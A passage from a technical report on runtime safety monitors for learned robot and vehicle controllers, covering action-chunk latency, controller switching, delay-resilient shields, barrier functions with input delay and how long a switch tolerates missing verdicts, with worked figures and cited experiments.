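In the worst case, the event happens just after the camera takes the image for a call. The robot can then respond only after the next call, which means a delay of *L* + *E* in the asynchronous case.

Running the network in parallel therefore shortens the average reaction by only half of *L*. Lu and colleagues give the figures for π0.5 on a fast graphics card, where a call takes 80 ms and the robot executes three actions of 33.3 ms from each chunk. The average reaction time is 170 ms for synchronous and 130 ms for asynchronous execution. With 25 actions of 20 ms and a call of 100 ms, asynchronous execution would remove all the pauses but shorten the average reaction only from 400 to 350 ms.

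Smoothing the joins does not change this timing. Tang and colleagues criticise real-time chunking for adding to the delay, because its extra calculation slows each call. In tests by Black and colleagues, it increased the time per call from 76 ms to 97 ms. A later version learns to join chunks during training and avoids most of this increase. According to Lu and colleagues, its reaction time is similar to that of simple switching.

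Lu and colleagues shorten the reaction time by refining the first action of a chunk in one step instead of ten and sending it to the robot while the network is still refining the later actions. This reduces the average reaction time from 130 to 112 ms on the fast card and from 470 to 372 ms on a slower one. In a table-tennis test, the synchronous robot did not respond to the ball. The version trained to join its chunks scored somewhat higher than the one that simply switched between them, because it swung the bat more smoothly. The faster method scored highest.

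Frequent replanning can even make delicate work impossible. In *React When You Need To* (September 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues compared intervals between calls on a robot arm that executed 30 actions a second. In one task, the arm had to grasp a cube and carry it past a hand that kept moving into its path. In another, it had to place an object on a moving plate. Each result comes from 20 attempts.

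| When the network computes a new chunk | Grasp the cube, no moving hand | Avoid the moving hand | Place on the moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the old chunk ends (synchronous) | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 45 periods after the last call ends | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 5 periods after the last call ends | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Immediately after the last call | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| Real-time chunking | 0% | 95% | 40% |
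| When the scene changes | 100% | 100% | 85% |

When calls were frequent, the gripper tended to push the cube away before it could grasp it, and when they were rare, the arm collided with the hand. The method in the last row waits as long as possible between calls and calls the network early only when something changes. To detect changes, a small network compares the current image with the one from the last call up to 15 times a second, and two consecutive high scores trigger a new call.

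Real-time chunking failed at every grasp in this test, but something in the set-up probably contributed. It started a call every 28 periods, while another version started one every 30 and never failed, so the frequency of the calls can't explain the failure. Black and colleagues' robots also used real-time chunking to pick up and strike a match.

### When the monitor rejects the old plan

Keeping a new plan close to the old one makes sense only while the old one is safe. Suppose a monitor rejects a chunk because someone has put a hand in the robot's path. Real-time chunking would still freeze the actions that run while the new chunk is computed, and pull the following ones towards the rejected path. With 200 ms of added delay, it froze about 16 actions, or 320 ms of movement. Black and colleagues did not combine their method with a monitor, so this conflict is inferred from how the method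 works.

Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence. When someone moved the plate, the rest of the old chunk still led to the plate's previous position. Their method nevertheless blends the two chunks. If they overlap by *N* actions, the weight of the old chunk for action *i*, counted from 0, is

*w* = (e<sup>−*βx*</sup> − e<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*β*</sup>), with *x* = *i* / (*N* − 1) and *β* = 1.2.

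The old chunk's weight falls from 1 to 0. With an overlap of 40 actions, it outweighs the new chunk for the first 14, which take almost half a second. The arm still avoided the hand in all 20 attempts, so a gradual change can be fast enough when the danger is not immediate, but it would be too slow for a hand the arm would hit in 100 ms.

A designer could resolve the conflict by sending the verdict to the planner as well as to the switch. After an "unsafe" verdict, the planner would set the weights of the rejected actions to zero. The new chunk would then have to start from the robot's actual position and speed but not follow the old path. VLA-Corrector similarly discards the rest of a chunk and steers the next one away from the deviation.

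The frozen actions are still a problem because the network fits the new chunk to them while the robot is supposed to be executing them. If the backup controller takes over during that time, the robot never executes them, and the new chunk starts from the wrong place. The network would have to plan from where the backup controller leaves the robot.

### Jolts and chattering at the switch

The backup controller's commands do not depend on what the learned controller was doing. If the example vehicle is driving at constant speed and the backup controller commands full braking, the deceleration rises from 0 to 6 m/s². If the brakes reach that deceleration within one 20 ms period, the jerk is 300 m/s³. If the learned controller was accelerating the vehicle at 3 m/s², the jerk is 450 m/s³.

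A backup controller can also cause a jolt when it takes over. Many controllers accumulate past errors to remove small, lasting deviations. If such a controller runs in the background without controlling the machine, the errors keep adding up, and its first command may be far too strong. To prevent this, engineers make the backup controller track the command that the actuators receive.

Chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, repeats the jolt. Suppose the monitor enforces a speed limit of 15 m/s, and the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever it is in command. The "unsafe" verdict takes effect 120 ms after the vehicle crosses the limit, when the speed is 15.24 m/s. The backup controller then brakes at 6 m/s². The "safe" verdict takes effect 120 ms after the vehicle drops below the limit, when the speed is 14.28 m/s. The learned controller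 accelerates again, and the cycle repeats.

| Delay of the verdict | Range of speeds | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 14.88 to 15.04 m/s | 0.11 s |
| 120 ms | 14.28 to 15.24 m/s | 0.64 s |
| 300 ms | 13.20 to 15.60 m/s | 1.60 s |

These figures ignore rounding to whole control periods. A longer delay slows the switching but makes the swings in speed proportionally larger. Each change of controller alters the acceleration by 8 m/s², whatever the delay.

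Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design backup controllers for a switch of this kind. The backup controller takes over when the machine's state leaves an inner region and hands back control when the state re-enters it. With a single boundary for both decisions, a learned controller that keeps pushing the state outwards can cause the same cycle. Adhikary and Dey also warn that switching between controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each is stable by itself.

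### Hard corrections after a late start

The later an intervention starts, the less gradual it can be. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 25 m ahead of the example vehicle. The vehicle needs 18.75 m to stop if full braking takes effect immediately, which leaves 6.25 m for building up the braking gradually. Each millisecond of delay shortens that distance.

| Delay before braking starts | Time left to build up full braking | Lowest jerk that still prevents a collision |
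|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.82 s | 7.4 m/s³ |
| 120 ms | 0.61 s | 9.9 m/s³ |
| 300 ms | 0.24 s | 26 m/s³ |
| 400 ms | 0.03 s | 180 m/s³ |

Above 417 ms, the vehicle hits the obstacle however abruptly it brakes.

In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) measured the effect of early correction on a robot arm by comparing two filters on the same learned controller. The distance filter uses the current distance between the robot's hand and the obstacle. The reachability filter computes the path the learned controller would follow from the present state and finds the smallest distance to the obstacle along it. It corrects the motion if that path would enter a safety zone around the obstacle, even if the hand is still far away.

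The arm poured from a bottle, put a bottle on a shelf and laid down a standing plate, with a fixed sphere of 5 cm radius as the obstacle. In the table, lead is the time between the first correction and the closest approach, and jerk is the root mean square of the commanded values, an average that gives more weight to large values.

| Task | Lead, reachability filter | Lead, distance filter | Jerk, reachability filter | Jerk, distance filter |
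|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle to shelf | 2.12 s | 0.11 s | 163 m/s³ | 460 m/s³ |
| Pouring | 1.11 s | 0.12 s | 281 m/s³ | 1,104 m/s³ |
| Laying down a plate | 0.86 s | 0.12 s | 85 m/s³ | 92 m/s³ |

The arm never touched the obstacle with either filter. The early corrections reduced the jerk by 65% to 75% in the first two tasks but by only 8% in the third. Correcting early did not always reduce the time spent correcting. With the plate, the reachability filter was active 20.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the distance filter. In a separate simulation of a path that passed close to an obstacle without touching it, only the distance filter intervened, and it did not need to.

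Vats and colleagues varied how far ahead the filter looked and did not delay its verdicts. But how far ahead a filter looks also determines how much delay it can tolerate. If every correction took effect 300 ms late, the distance filter would act only after the closest approach, while the reachability filter would still have at least 0.56 s left.

The comparison also depended on being able to calculate the learned controller's future path. This was possible in these tests because the controller received only the arm's position and orientation. To predict the path of a controller that uses camera images, the filter would first have to predict the images.

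### Smoother switching and its price

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The pendulum's switch uses it, intervening at 1 and handing back control below 0.1, and VLA-Corrector uses two thresholds to count its abnormal scores. In the speed-limit example, if the backup controller takes over above 15 m/s and hands back control below 14 m/s, a cycle with a 120 ms delay takes 1.31 s instead of 0.64 s. The vehicle then jolts about half as often, but its average speed falls from 14.8 to 14.3 m/s. Hysteresis doesn't end the cycle, because the learned controller still accelerates whenever it has control. A backup controller that only limited the acceleration could hold the vehicle at 15 m/s without switching back and forth.

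A minimum dwell time requires a controller to stay in command for a certain period. It can also prevent the instability that Adhikary and Dey describe. They call a controller exponentially stable if the machine's error after *k* periods is at most

*M* × *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> × initial error,

with *δ* below 1. If *M* is greater than 1, the error may grow at first, and a switch that changes controllers too soon may catch only the growth. For *M* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, the bound falls below the initial error after seven periods. If both controllers steer towards the same state and each stays in command for at least seven periods, or 140 ms, the error shrinks from one switch to the next.

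A dwell time for the learned controller would delay interventions, so for safety it should apply only to the backup controller. It then lengthens the intervention after each false alarm. If the example vehicle has to brake fully for at least one second, a single false alarm slows it from 15 to 9 m/s.

A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. If the example vehicle limits its jerk to 10 m/s³, it needs 0.6 s to reach full braking instead of 20 ms. During that time it brakes at half strength on average. For a deceleration *a* and a build-up time *t*, the additional stopping distance is

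*v* × *t*/2 − *a* × *t*²/24.

| Jerk limit | Time to reach full braking | Additional stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s³ | 0.02 s | 0.15 m |
| 30 m/s³ | 0.2 s | 1.5 m |
| 10 m/s³ | 0.6 s | 4.4 m |
| 5 m/s³ | 1.2 s | 8.6 m |

The second term is small, so a gradual build-up of braking adds about as much stopping distance as a delay half as long. The jerk limit of 10 m/s³ lengthens the stop by nearly as much as a monitor delay of 300 ms, which adds 4.5 m. With both, the vehicle needs 27.7 m to stop. If the designer allows for the delay but not the jerk limit, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7.3 m/s.

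A rate limit can also destabilise steering. Suppose the steering command swings by 0.1 radians to either side at 6 rad/s, so it changes at up to 0.6 radians a second. If the limit is half of that, the steering lags the command by about 38°. That is most of the 43° phase margin of the example's steering loop with an asynchronous monitor.

Blending moves gradually from the learned controller's command to the backup controller's. This removes the jolt, but the learned controller still partly controls the vehicle during the change. If the learned controller is commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the commands are blended over 0.6 s, the vehicle needs 25.6 m to stop, 6.8 m more than with immediate full braking. The blended command may also be worse than either controller's own command. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup controller steers right, the vehicle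 drives straight at the obstacle for part of the change.

Blending and rate limits don't use up stopping distance when the backup controller hands control back to the learned one, so a designer can make that change as gentle as passengers like. When the backup controller intervenes, the switch can set the jerk based on the remaining distance. With a 120 ms delay, the vehicle can limit its jerk to 10 m/s³ for an obstacle 25 m away, but it needs about 53 m/s³ for one 21.4 m away.

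## Checking the state the system will be in when the verdict takes effect

An intervention must start early to be gentle, and a monitor can gain time by checking where the machine may be when the verdict takes effect, instead of where it was when the sensors measured it. The monitor starts from the last measurement and computes every state that the machine and its surroundings could reach during the delay. It returns "safe" only if the backup controller could still take over from every one of them.

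### Known commands and unknown movements

The machine's own motion during the delay depends largely on the commands it receives, which its computer can record. No such record exists for a pedestrian or another driver, so the monitor can only assume a limit on how fast they move or accelerate and account for every motion within that limit.

Knowing the commands can make a large difference. The table shows how much free road the example vehicle needs in front of a stationary obstacle with a 300 ms delay, measured from the vehicle's position when it was travelling at 15 m/s.

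| Commands during the delay | Distance covered in 300 ms | Speed afterwards | Free road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, with acceleration of up to 3 m/s² | 4.6 m | 15.9 m/s | 25.7 m |
| Known: constant speed | 4.5 m | 15.0 m/s | 23.3 m |
| Known: braking at 5 m/s² | 4.3 m | 13.5 m/s | 19.5 m |

The normal stop described earlier begins 23.5 m from the obstacle. A monitor that assumes constant speed interrupts it at about 19.4 m, and one that has to allow for acceleration would interrupt it immediately. A monitor that uses the braking commands lets the vehicle complete the stop, because the predicted state leaves enough room at every point.

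Where the delay arises determines whether the commands are known. If the measurement arrives late but the check is fast, the vehicle has already sent every command the prediction needs, and the monitor can look them up. If the check is slow, the controller keeps computing new commands while the check runs, so the monitor has to assume the worst-case commands unless the controller commits to an action chunk in advance. A designer can also have a remote computer interpret the images and return the obstacle's position, while the vehicle's computer adds the prediction from its record of sent commands just before it releases a new one.

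### Delay-resilient shields

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) developed shields that guarantee safety for any delay up to a fixed number of steps. They describe driving as a game between the agent, which chooses the car's actions, and the environment, which chooses what everyone else does. The game has a finite number of states, such as combinations of positions and speeds, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe one.

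When there is no delay, an algorithm solves the game by working backwards. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to avoid a marked state. It repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. From every remaining state, the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield stores all the actions that keep the game in these states, so it interferes only when it has to.

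With a delay of three steps, the shield receives the state from three steps ago but must choose an action for the current state. It therefore needs a record of the three actions the car has carried out since. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives an abstract example of why this record matters. A concrete version is a robot on a walkway three cells wide that has to step left or right at every turn. The shield's latest information is that the robot was in the middle one turn ago. If the shield has a record that the robot then stepped left, it can choose the only safe action, a step right. Without that record, either step might take the robot over the edge, so the shield has no safe action to offer.

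Remembering past actions makes the game much larger. In the driving test described below, each of two cars can have 51 positions and 21 speeds, which gives about 1.15 million combinations. With three possible actions per step, remembering three actions multiplies this by 27, to about 31 million.

To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm solves the game for a delay of zero, then one step, then two, and so on, using each solution to find the next. Suppose the delay is two steps, and the car has braked and then coasted since the observed state. The algorithm lists every state the environment can bring about while the car brakes, because the shield will observe one of these next. From each listed state, only the coasting is still unobserved, so the solution for a delay of one step already contains the safe actions. An action is safe for a delay of two steps if that solution contains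 it for every listed state.

Between rounds, the algorithm discards every state in which the agent can no longer guarantee safety, since a longer delay can't make such a state safe. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the delay. The thesis also covers shields that store fewer past actions than the delay has steps. These shields must account for every action the agent could have taken in the steps they don't store.

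When the shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may be available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare choosing by robustness with choosing by controllability. Robustness is the number of steps on the shortest path from a state to an unsafe one. Controllability is the longest delay at which the agent could still guarantee safety from that state. The present state is unknown, so the shield picks the action with the best average value across all the states the car could be in. Robustness takes less computation, because controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to a chosen maximum.

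They compared the two on a simulated grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. Each figure is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

| Delay | Treasures, robustness | Treasures, controllability | Interventions, robustness | Interventions, controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
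| 3 steps | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With controllability, the shield intervened somewhat less often at short delays, but not at three steps. The delay mattered far more than the choice between the two. With three steps of delay, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures because the shield kept it further away from where it had last seen the child.

### Shielded driving in a simulator

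Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using a more reckless version of its standard automated driver. Each step lasted 0.5 s, and all the shields chose replacement actions by robustness.

In the model of the pedestrian scenario, a person can move up to 1 m in any direction per step, so after three steps of delay they may be up to 3 m from their last observed position. Suppose the car was 30 m from a pedestrian at the measurement and has coasted at 8 m/s for those three steps, or 1.5 s. It has covered 12 m, so the distance would be 18 m if the pedestrian had stood still. The shield has to choose an action that is safe for every distance from 15 to 21 m. Each further step of delay widens this range by 1 m at each end, while the car's own movement only shifts it.

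In the model, a state is unsafe if the car drives faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is. Shields built for longer delays started braking when the pedestrian was further away.

In the other scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. It did so in every test, across different starting positions and speeds. Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays it braked earlier, but also switched on and off several times during one approach. This switching happened because the shield has to allow for the worst the other car might have done, not because verdicts arrived late. When a newer observation shows that the other car did something milder, the learned controller's action becomes safe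 again. The hysteresis and dwell times that reduce chattering could help here too, but they would make interventions longer.

Computing a shield takes place before the drive, and the time rises steeply with the delay.

| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | Not reported | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

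These times are short for a computation done once, but they depend on the coarse time step. Each additional step of delay multiplies the computation time by about 3.5. With 20 ms steps, matching the example vehicle's control period, a delay of 120 ms would be six steps and one of 300 ms would be fifteen. If that growth continued, the two-car shield would take about two hours to compute for six steps and nearly two decades for fifteen. A finer time step would also need a finer grid of positions and speeds, which would add more computation.

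Coarse time steps can make the shield overestimate the delay. A delay of 120 ms counts as a full step of 500 ms, so the shield allows for 380 ms of delay that doesn't exist. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 5.7 m in that time.

The grid also weakens the guarantee. In the car model, positions are multiples of 2 m and speeds are whole metres per second. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s covers 7.25 m in one step, which the model has to round. To be safe, Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking. The pedestrian tests still occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action, which they attribute to discretisation errors. The car never violated the safety rule in these tests. But according to the proof, a shielded car never enters such a state, so the proof applies to the game on the grid and not fully to the simulated car.

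### Barrier functions at the predicted state

A control barrier function avoids the grid by working with continuous positions and speeds. It is a formula *h* that assigns each state *x* a safety margin, which is zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A safety filter requires every command *u* to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γ* × *h*.

The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. If the learned controller's command breaks this rule, the filter replaces the command with the closest one that obeys the rule.

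With a delay *τ*, a command computed now acts on a state that the machine reaches only later. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, therefore apply the rule to the predicted state

*x*<sub>p</sub> = *x*(*t*) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*τ*</sup> *F*(*x*(*t* + *s*), *u*(*t* + *s* − *τ*)) d*s*.

*F* is the model of the machine, which gives the rate at which the state changes under a command. The formula starts from the measured state and applies each queued command at the moment it will take effect. If the prediction is exact, the predicted state responds to new commands without delay. The filter can then use the same rule as before, with *h* and its rate of change evaluated at *x*<sub>p</sub>.

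Their main example is a car that follows another one, with a delay of 1 s between a command and its effect. In a passenger car, the engine and transmission alone can cause 0.5 to 1 s of delay. The safety margin is

*h* = 2 × gap − speed,

so at 20 m/s the gap must be at least 10 m. With *γ* = 3 and without air and rolling resistance, the rule limits the following car's acceleration to

*u* ≤ 2 × (speed of the car in front − own speed) + 3 × *h*.

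Suppose the following car drives at 20 m/s, the car in front at 15 m/s, and the queue contains no braking or acceleration. The table gives the highest acceleration the rule allows at two gaps.

| State used by the filter | Gap 18 m | Gap 16 m |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 38 m/s² | 26 m/s² |
| Predicted, car in front keeps its speed | 8 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| Predicted, car in front may brake at 2.5 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | −16.5 m/s² |

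A limit of 26 or 38 m/s² is far beyond what a car can do, so a filter that uses the measured state does not brake at either gap. A filter that uses the predicted state brakes at 4 m/s² when the gap is 16 m. If it also allows for braking by the car in front, it already has to brake when the gap is 18 m. No ordinary car can brake at 16.5 m/s², so this filter would have to start braking early enough to avoid a state that requires it.

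The last row uses a margin for the uncertain motion of the car in front. If that car can accelerate or brake at up to *a*, then after a delay *τ* its speed differs from the prediction by at most *a* × *τ* and its position by at most *a* × *τ*²/2. With *a* = 2.5 m/s² and *τ* = 1 s, these limits are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m. At 300 ms, the position error is at most 11 cm, because it grows with the square of the delay. The pedestrian in the CARLA model could be 60 cm away after 300 ms, because that model lets a person turn round instantly at 2 m/s.

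Molnar and colleagues simulated all three filters. The one without prediction broke the safety limit even while the lead car drove at constant speed. Prediction alone worked until the lead car braked at 2 m/s². The filter that allowed for braking of up to 2.5 m/s² kept the following car safe throughout, at a slightly larger distance than necessary.

In another simulation, a Segway had to duck under a moving obstacle. When the filter ignored a delay of only 0.1 s, the Segway hit the obstacle, and the filter commanded much larger motor voltages than it did without delay. When the filter used prediction and a margin for the obstacle's uncertain speed, the Segway first reversed to gain time and then leaned forward under the obstacle.

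Errors in predicting the machine's own state need a margin too. If the prediction is wrong by at most *ε*, the rule becomes

d*h*/d*t* − (*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> × |*u*|) × *ε* ≥ −*γ* × *h*,

where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> measure how sensitive the terms of the rule are to an error in the state. The margin grows with the size of the command because a strong command has a more uncertain effect.

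The delay itself may be uncertain. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a car approaching a slower one. The car's commands took 1.2 s to act, but the filter assumed 0.6 s. Without a margin, the car came too close. With a margin that was large near the safety limit and shrank farther from it, the car kept its distance and stayed within its braking limit of 1.96 m/s². If the prediction error is larger than the margin covers, the proof still guarantees that the car stays within a somewhat larger set of states.

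A bigger margin doesn't always help, because it can require more braking than the brakes can deliver. Kiss and colleagues derive a test for whether some command satisfies both the distance rule and the braking limit. They note that adding margins may make two compatible rules conflict. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) instead estimates the delay while the machine runs. The error in this estimate bounds the error in the predicted state, so a better estimate allows a smaller margin.

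A filter cannot change commands that have already been sent, so Molnar, Kiss and their colleagues have to assume that the machine stays safe for one delay after the filter starts. For the first steps, before any observation arrives, Cano Córdoba's shields similarly need a sequence of actions that is safe from the starting state. The same problem can occur later if a person steps into the road so close to the car that the queued commands already lead to a collision.

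### The time between checks

A monitor can also miss what happens between checks. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) starts from the danger set, the states from which no control can prevent a failure. A filter that reacts when the machine reaches the edge of this set works if it checks continuously. If it checks only every 0.2 s, the machine can be outside the set at one check and inside it at the next, when it is too late to prevent a failure.

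Borquez expands the danger set to include every state from which the machine could enter it within one time step, assuming the worst possible disturbance and the worst possible command. The calculation does not depend on what the learned controller will do, so it suits a slow monitor, which does not have the commands in advance.

In the tests, a simulated robot car drove at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles. Its main controller was designed to ignore the obstacles. Each figure in the table is the number of collision-free runs out of 100.

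| Time between checks | Original danger set | Enlarged danger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The enlarged set prevented most collisions but not all, even though Borquez gives a proof of safety and the simulation used an exact model and perfect measurements. The proof assumes that the safety controller can keep the car out of the original danger set once it takes over. That holds if the controller can adjust the steering continuously, but in the simulation it had to hold each steering command for a whole time step. Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to this mismatch and says that the method gives no guarantee.

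The results improved with longer steps. According to Borquez, this is because a longer step enlarges the danger set more, while the main controller never behaves as badly as the calculation assumes, so some of the extra room makes up for other errors. Rounding may also have affected the results, since at 0.1 s the car can travel at most 3.3 cm between checks, and the calculation used a grid with 2 cm spacing.

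Borquez considers only the time between checks, but a designer can apply the same construction to a late verdict. The enlarged set must contain every state from which the machine could enter the danger set within the round-trip delay plus the time until the next verdict. If the example vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s², a delay of 120 ms and a verdict every 20 ms mean that the monitor would have to issue a negative verdict at 21.9 m instead of 18.75 m. If the monitor takes one measurement at a time, verdicts arrive only every 120 ms, so the total is 240 ms and the distance rises to 24.3 m.

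A monitor can calculate how long it may wait before the next check instead of checking at fixed intervals. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, does this for any safety margin whose rate of change has a known limit. For example, a vehicle may have to stay at least 3 m behind another. The gap can close at up to 8.5 m/s, and the vehicle acts on new information only every 0.3 s. The gap can shrink by 2.55 m in that time, so the vehicle needs an update before the gap falls below 5.55 m, and it must request the update 0.1 s earlier to allow for delivery. A 20 m gap would take at least 1.7 s to shrink to 5.55 m, so the vehicle could wait 1.6 s before requesting an update.

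Malik proves that no safe schedule can wait longer between updates, but this holds only for the assumed limit on the rate of change. If the gap usually closes at 2 m/s, most updates in a schedule designed for 8.5 m/s are unnecessary, and a limit that depends on the situation would allow longer intervals.

The published algorithm also differs from the theorem in that it requests an update only once a check finds the gap below 5.55 m, rather than 0.1 s earlier. A gap just above 5.55 m at one check may be down to 3 m by the next, and it can shrink by another 0.85 m before the update arrives. A threshold of 6.4 m would cover the extra 0.1 s.

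Malik's framework also assumes that an update restores safety at once, but the gap between two vehicles takes time to recover. A vehicle that is closing on another at 8.5 m/s and can reduce this speed by 6 m/s every second needs 6 m to stop closing the gap. The calculation is therefore valid only if the designer starts from the states in which braking can still keep the vehicles far enough apart, rather than from all states in which they are not yet too close.

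With that correction, the method can give each "safe" verdict its own expiry time instead of the fixed 200 ms used earlier. The table shows how long a verdict on the example vehicle stays valid if the vehicle may accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime.

| Distance to the obstacle at the measurement | "Safe" remains valid for |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 870 ms |
| 25 m | 270 ms |
| 20 m | 55 ms |

At 40 m, the vehicle could lose several verdicts in a row without risk. At 25 m, a verdict that takes 120 ms leaves 150 ms to spare, but one that takes 300 ms expires before it arrives. At 20 m, even a verdict with the typical delay arrives too late.

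### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods need a limit on the delay. If a shield built for one step of delay receives a position that is two steps old, a pedestrian may be 1 m outside the range it considers. The shield also uses the wrong commands to calculate the car's position. Overestimating the delay can also be unsafe. A predictor that assumes 300 ms when the true delay is 120 ms reapplies 180 ms of commands that have already taken effect. If those commands were full braking at 6 m/s², the predicted speed is 1.1 m/s too low.

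Timestamps and expiry times solve part of this problem. A shield can also hold back measurements that arrive early, so that it always works with the same delay. The time between a command and the brakes' response is harder to determine because no message records it. A vehicle that detects an excessive delay still needs a safe fallback plan ready to execute.

An inaccurate model causes a smaller error in the predicted state than in the danger set. Suppose the road is wet and the example vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6. If it brakes during a 300 ms delay, the predicted position is wrong by 9 cm and the predicted speed by 0.6 m/s. But the distance it needs to stop from 15 m/s rises from 18.75 to 28.1 m. A monitor that still assumes 6 m/s² would flag the danger more than 9 m too late, even if it predicted the state at the start of braking exactly. Always assuming weak brakes avoids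 this, but makes the vehicle intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads.

Assumed limits on other people's behaviour are the hardest to justify. The CARLA model limits pedestrians to 2 m/s, which is faster than the 1.6 m/s walking speed assumed in the machinery standard ISO 13855, but a runner can reach 4 m/s. After 1.5 s, the runner may be 6 m from the last observed position, twice the 3 m that the shield allows for. Uber's software in Tempe effectively set this limit to zero while it classified the woman as an unknown, stationary object.

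A higher limit covers more people but causes more needless interventions. If the shield has to assume that everyone on the pavement could run into the road at 4 m/s, the car may have to slow down for each of them. The limit also applies only to people the sensors have detected. If a child is behind a parked van, the shield has no last observed position to predict from. The designer must either assume that someone could step out of any hidden space or accept that the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

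## What the system does while a verdict is outstanding

Predicting the machine's state compensates for a late verdict only up to the delay the designer assumed. If the verdict takes longer or never arrives, the switch has to act without it.

### Two defaults on silence

While a verdict is outstanding, a switch can let the learned controller continue until the monitor returns an "unsafe" verdict, or only while the switch has a recent "safe" one. Emergency-stop circuits in factories work the second way. The machine runs only while current flows through the circuit, so a cut wire stops it.

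Suppose the example vehicle receives a verdict every 20 ms, with the typical delay of 120 ms and the expiry time of 200 ms used earlier.

| Fault | Continue until told to stop | Continue only while permission is fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict starts to take 300 ms | The vehicle drives on, and an objection takes effect 180 ms later than usual, after another 2.7 m | The vehicle brakes 100 ms after the last timely verdict and stays stopped, because each new verdict has expired on arrival |
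| The monitor crashes | The vehicle drives on without protection | The vehicle brakes 100 ms after the last verdict |
| The network drops | The vehicle drives on, even if the monitor is sending objections | The vehicle brakes after 100 ms, even if the monitor is sending approvals |

Under the permission rule, every lasting fault leads to a stop. Whether these stops are worthwhile depends on how often faults and hazards coincide. Suppose the monitor crashes once in 1,000 hours of driving, nobody notices for an hour, and the learned controller overlooks an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the two are unrelated, the controller overlooks an obstacle while the monitor is down once in 10 million hours. Over that time, the permission rule would prevent one collision and cause about 10,000 needless stops.

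But monitor crashes and overlooked obstacles may well be related, because a crowded street gives both programs more to compute and they may share a camera. If one monitor crash in a hundred coincides with an overlooked obstacle, the unprotected vehicle has a collision every 100,000 hours, and the permission rule causes only 100 stops for each collision it prevents.

A system that continues until told to stop can at least detect a dead monitor with a heartbeat, a message the monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. But if one part of the monitor sends the heartbeat and another computes the verdicts, the heartbeat may continue after the computation has frozen. Regular verdicts are a better heartbeat because the switch can check that their timestamps advance.

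### How long to tolerate silence

The vehicle can't brake for every missing verdict. At 50 checks a second, a monitor that misses one verdict in a thousand misses one every 20 seconds on average. The usual remedy is to brake only after several misses in a row. If each verdict goes missing with probability *p*, independently of the others, *n* misses in a row occur about once every

1 / (50 × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>) seconds.

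With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3, that is 20 million seconds, or about 230 days.

But network faults tend to come in bursts. Suppose a miss is followed by another with probability *q* = 0.5, while the overall rate stays at one in a thousand. The interval between stops is then

1 / (50 × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) seconds,

which for three misses is 160 seconds. The last column of the table gives the distance that the vehicle covers between the measurement behind its last verdict and the moment it brakes.

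| Misses in a row before braking | Stops if misses are independent | Stops if misses come in bursts | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 20 seconds | Every 40 seconds | 2.1 m |
| 2 | Every 5.6 hours | Every 80 seconds | 2.4 m |
| 3 | Every 230 days | Every 160 seconds | 2.7 m |
| 10 | Practically never | Every 5.7 hours | 4.8 m |
| 20 | Practically never | Every 240 days | 7.8 m |

With bursts, the designer has to tolerate 20 misses instead of three to make needless stops equally rare. The monitor then needs 26.6 m of free road instead of 21.5 m for a "safe" verdict.

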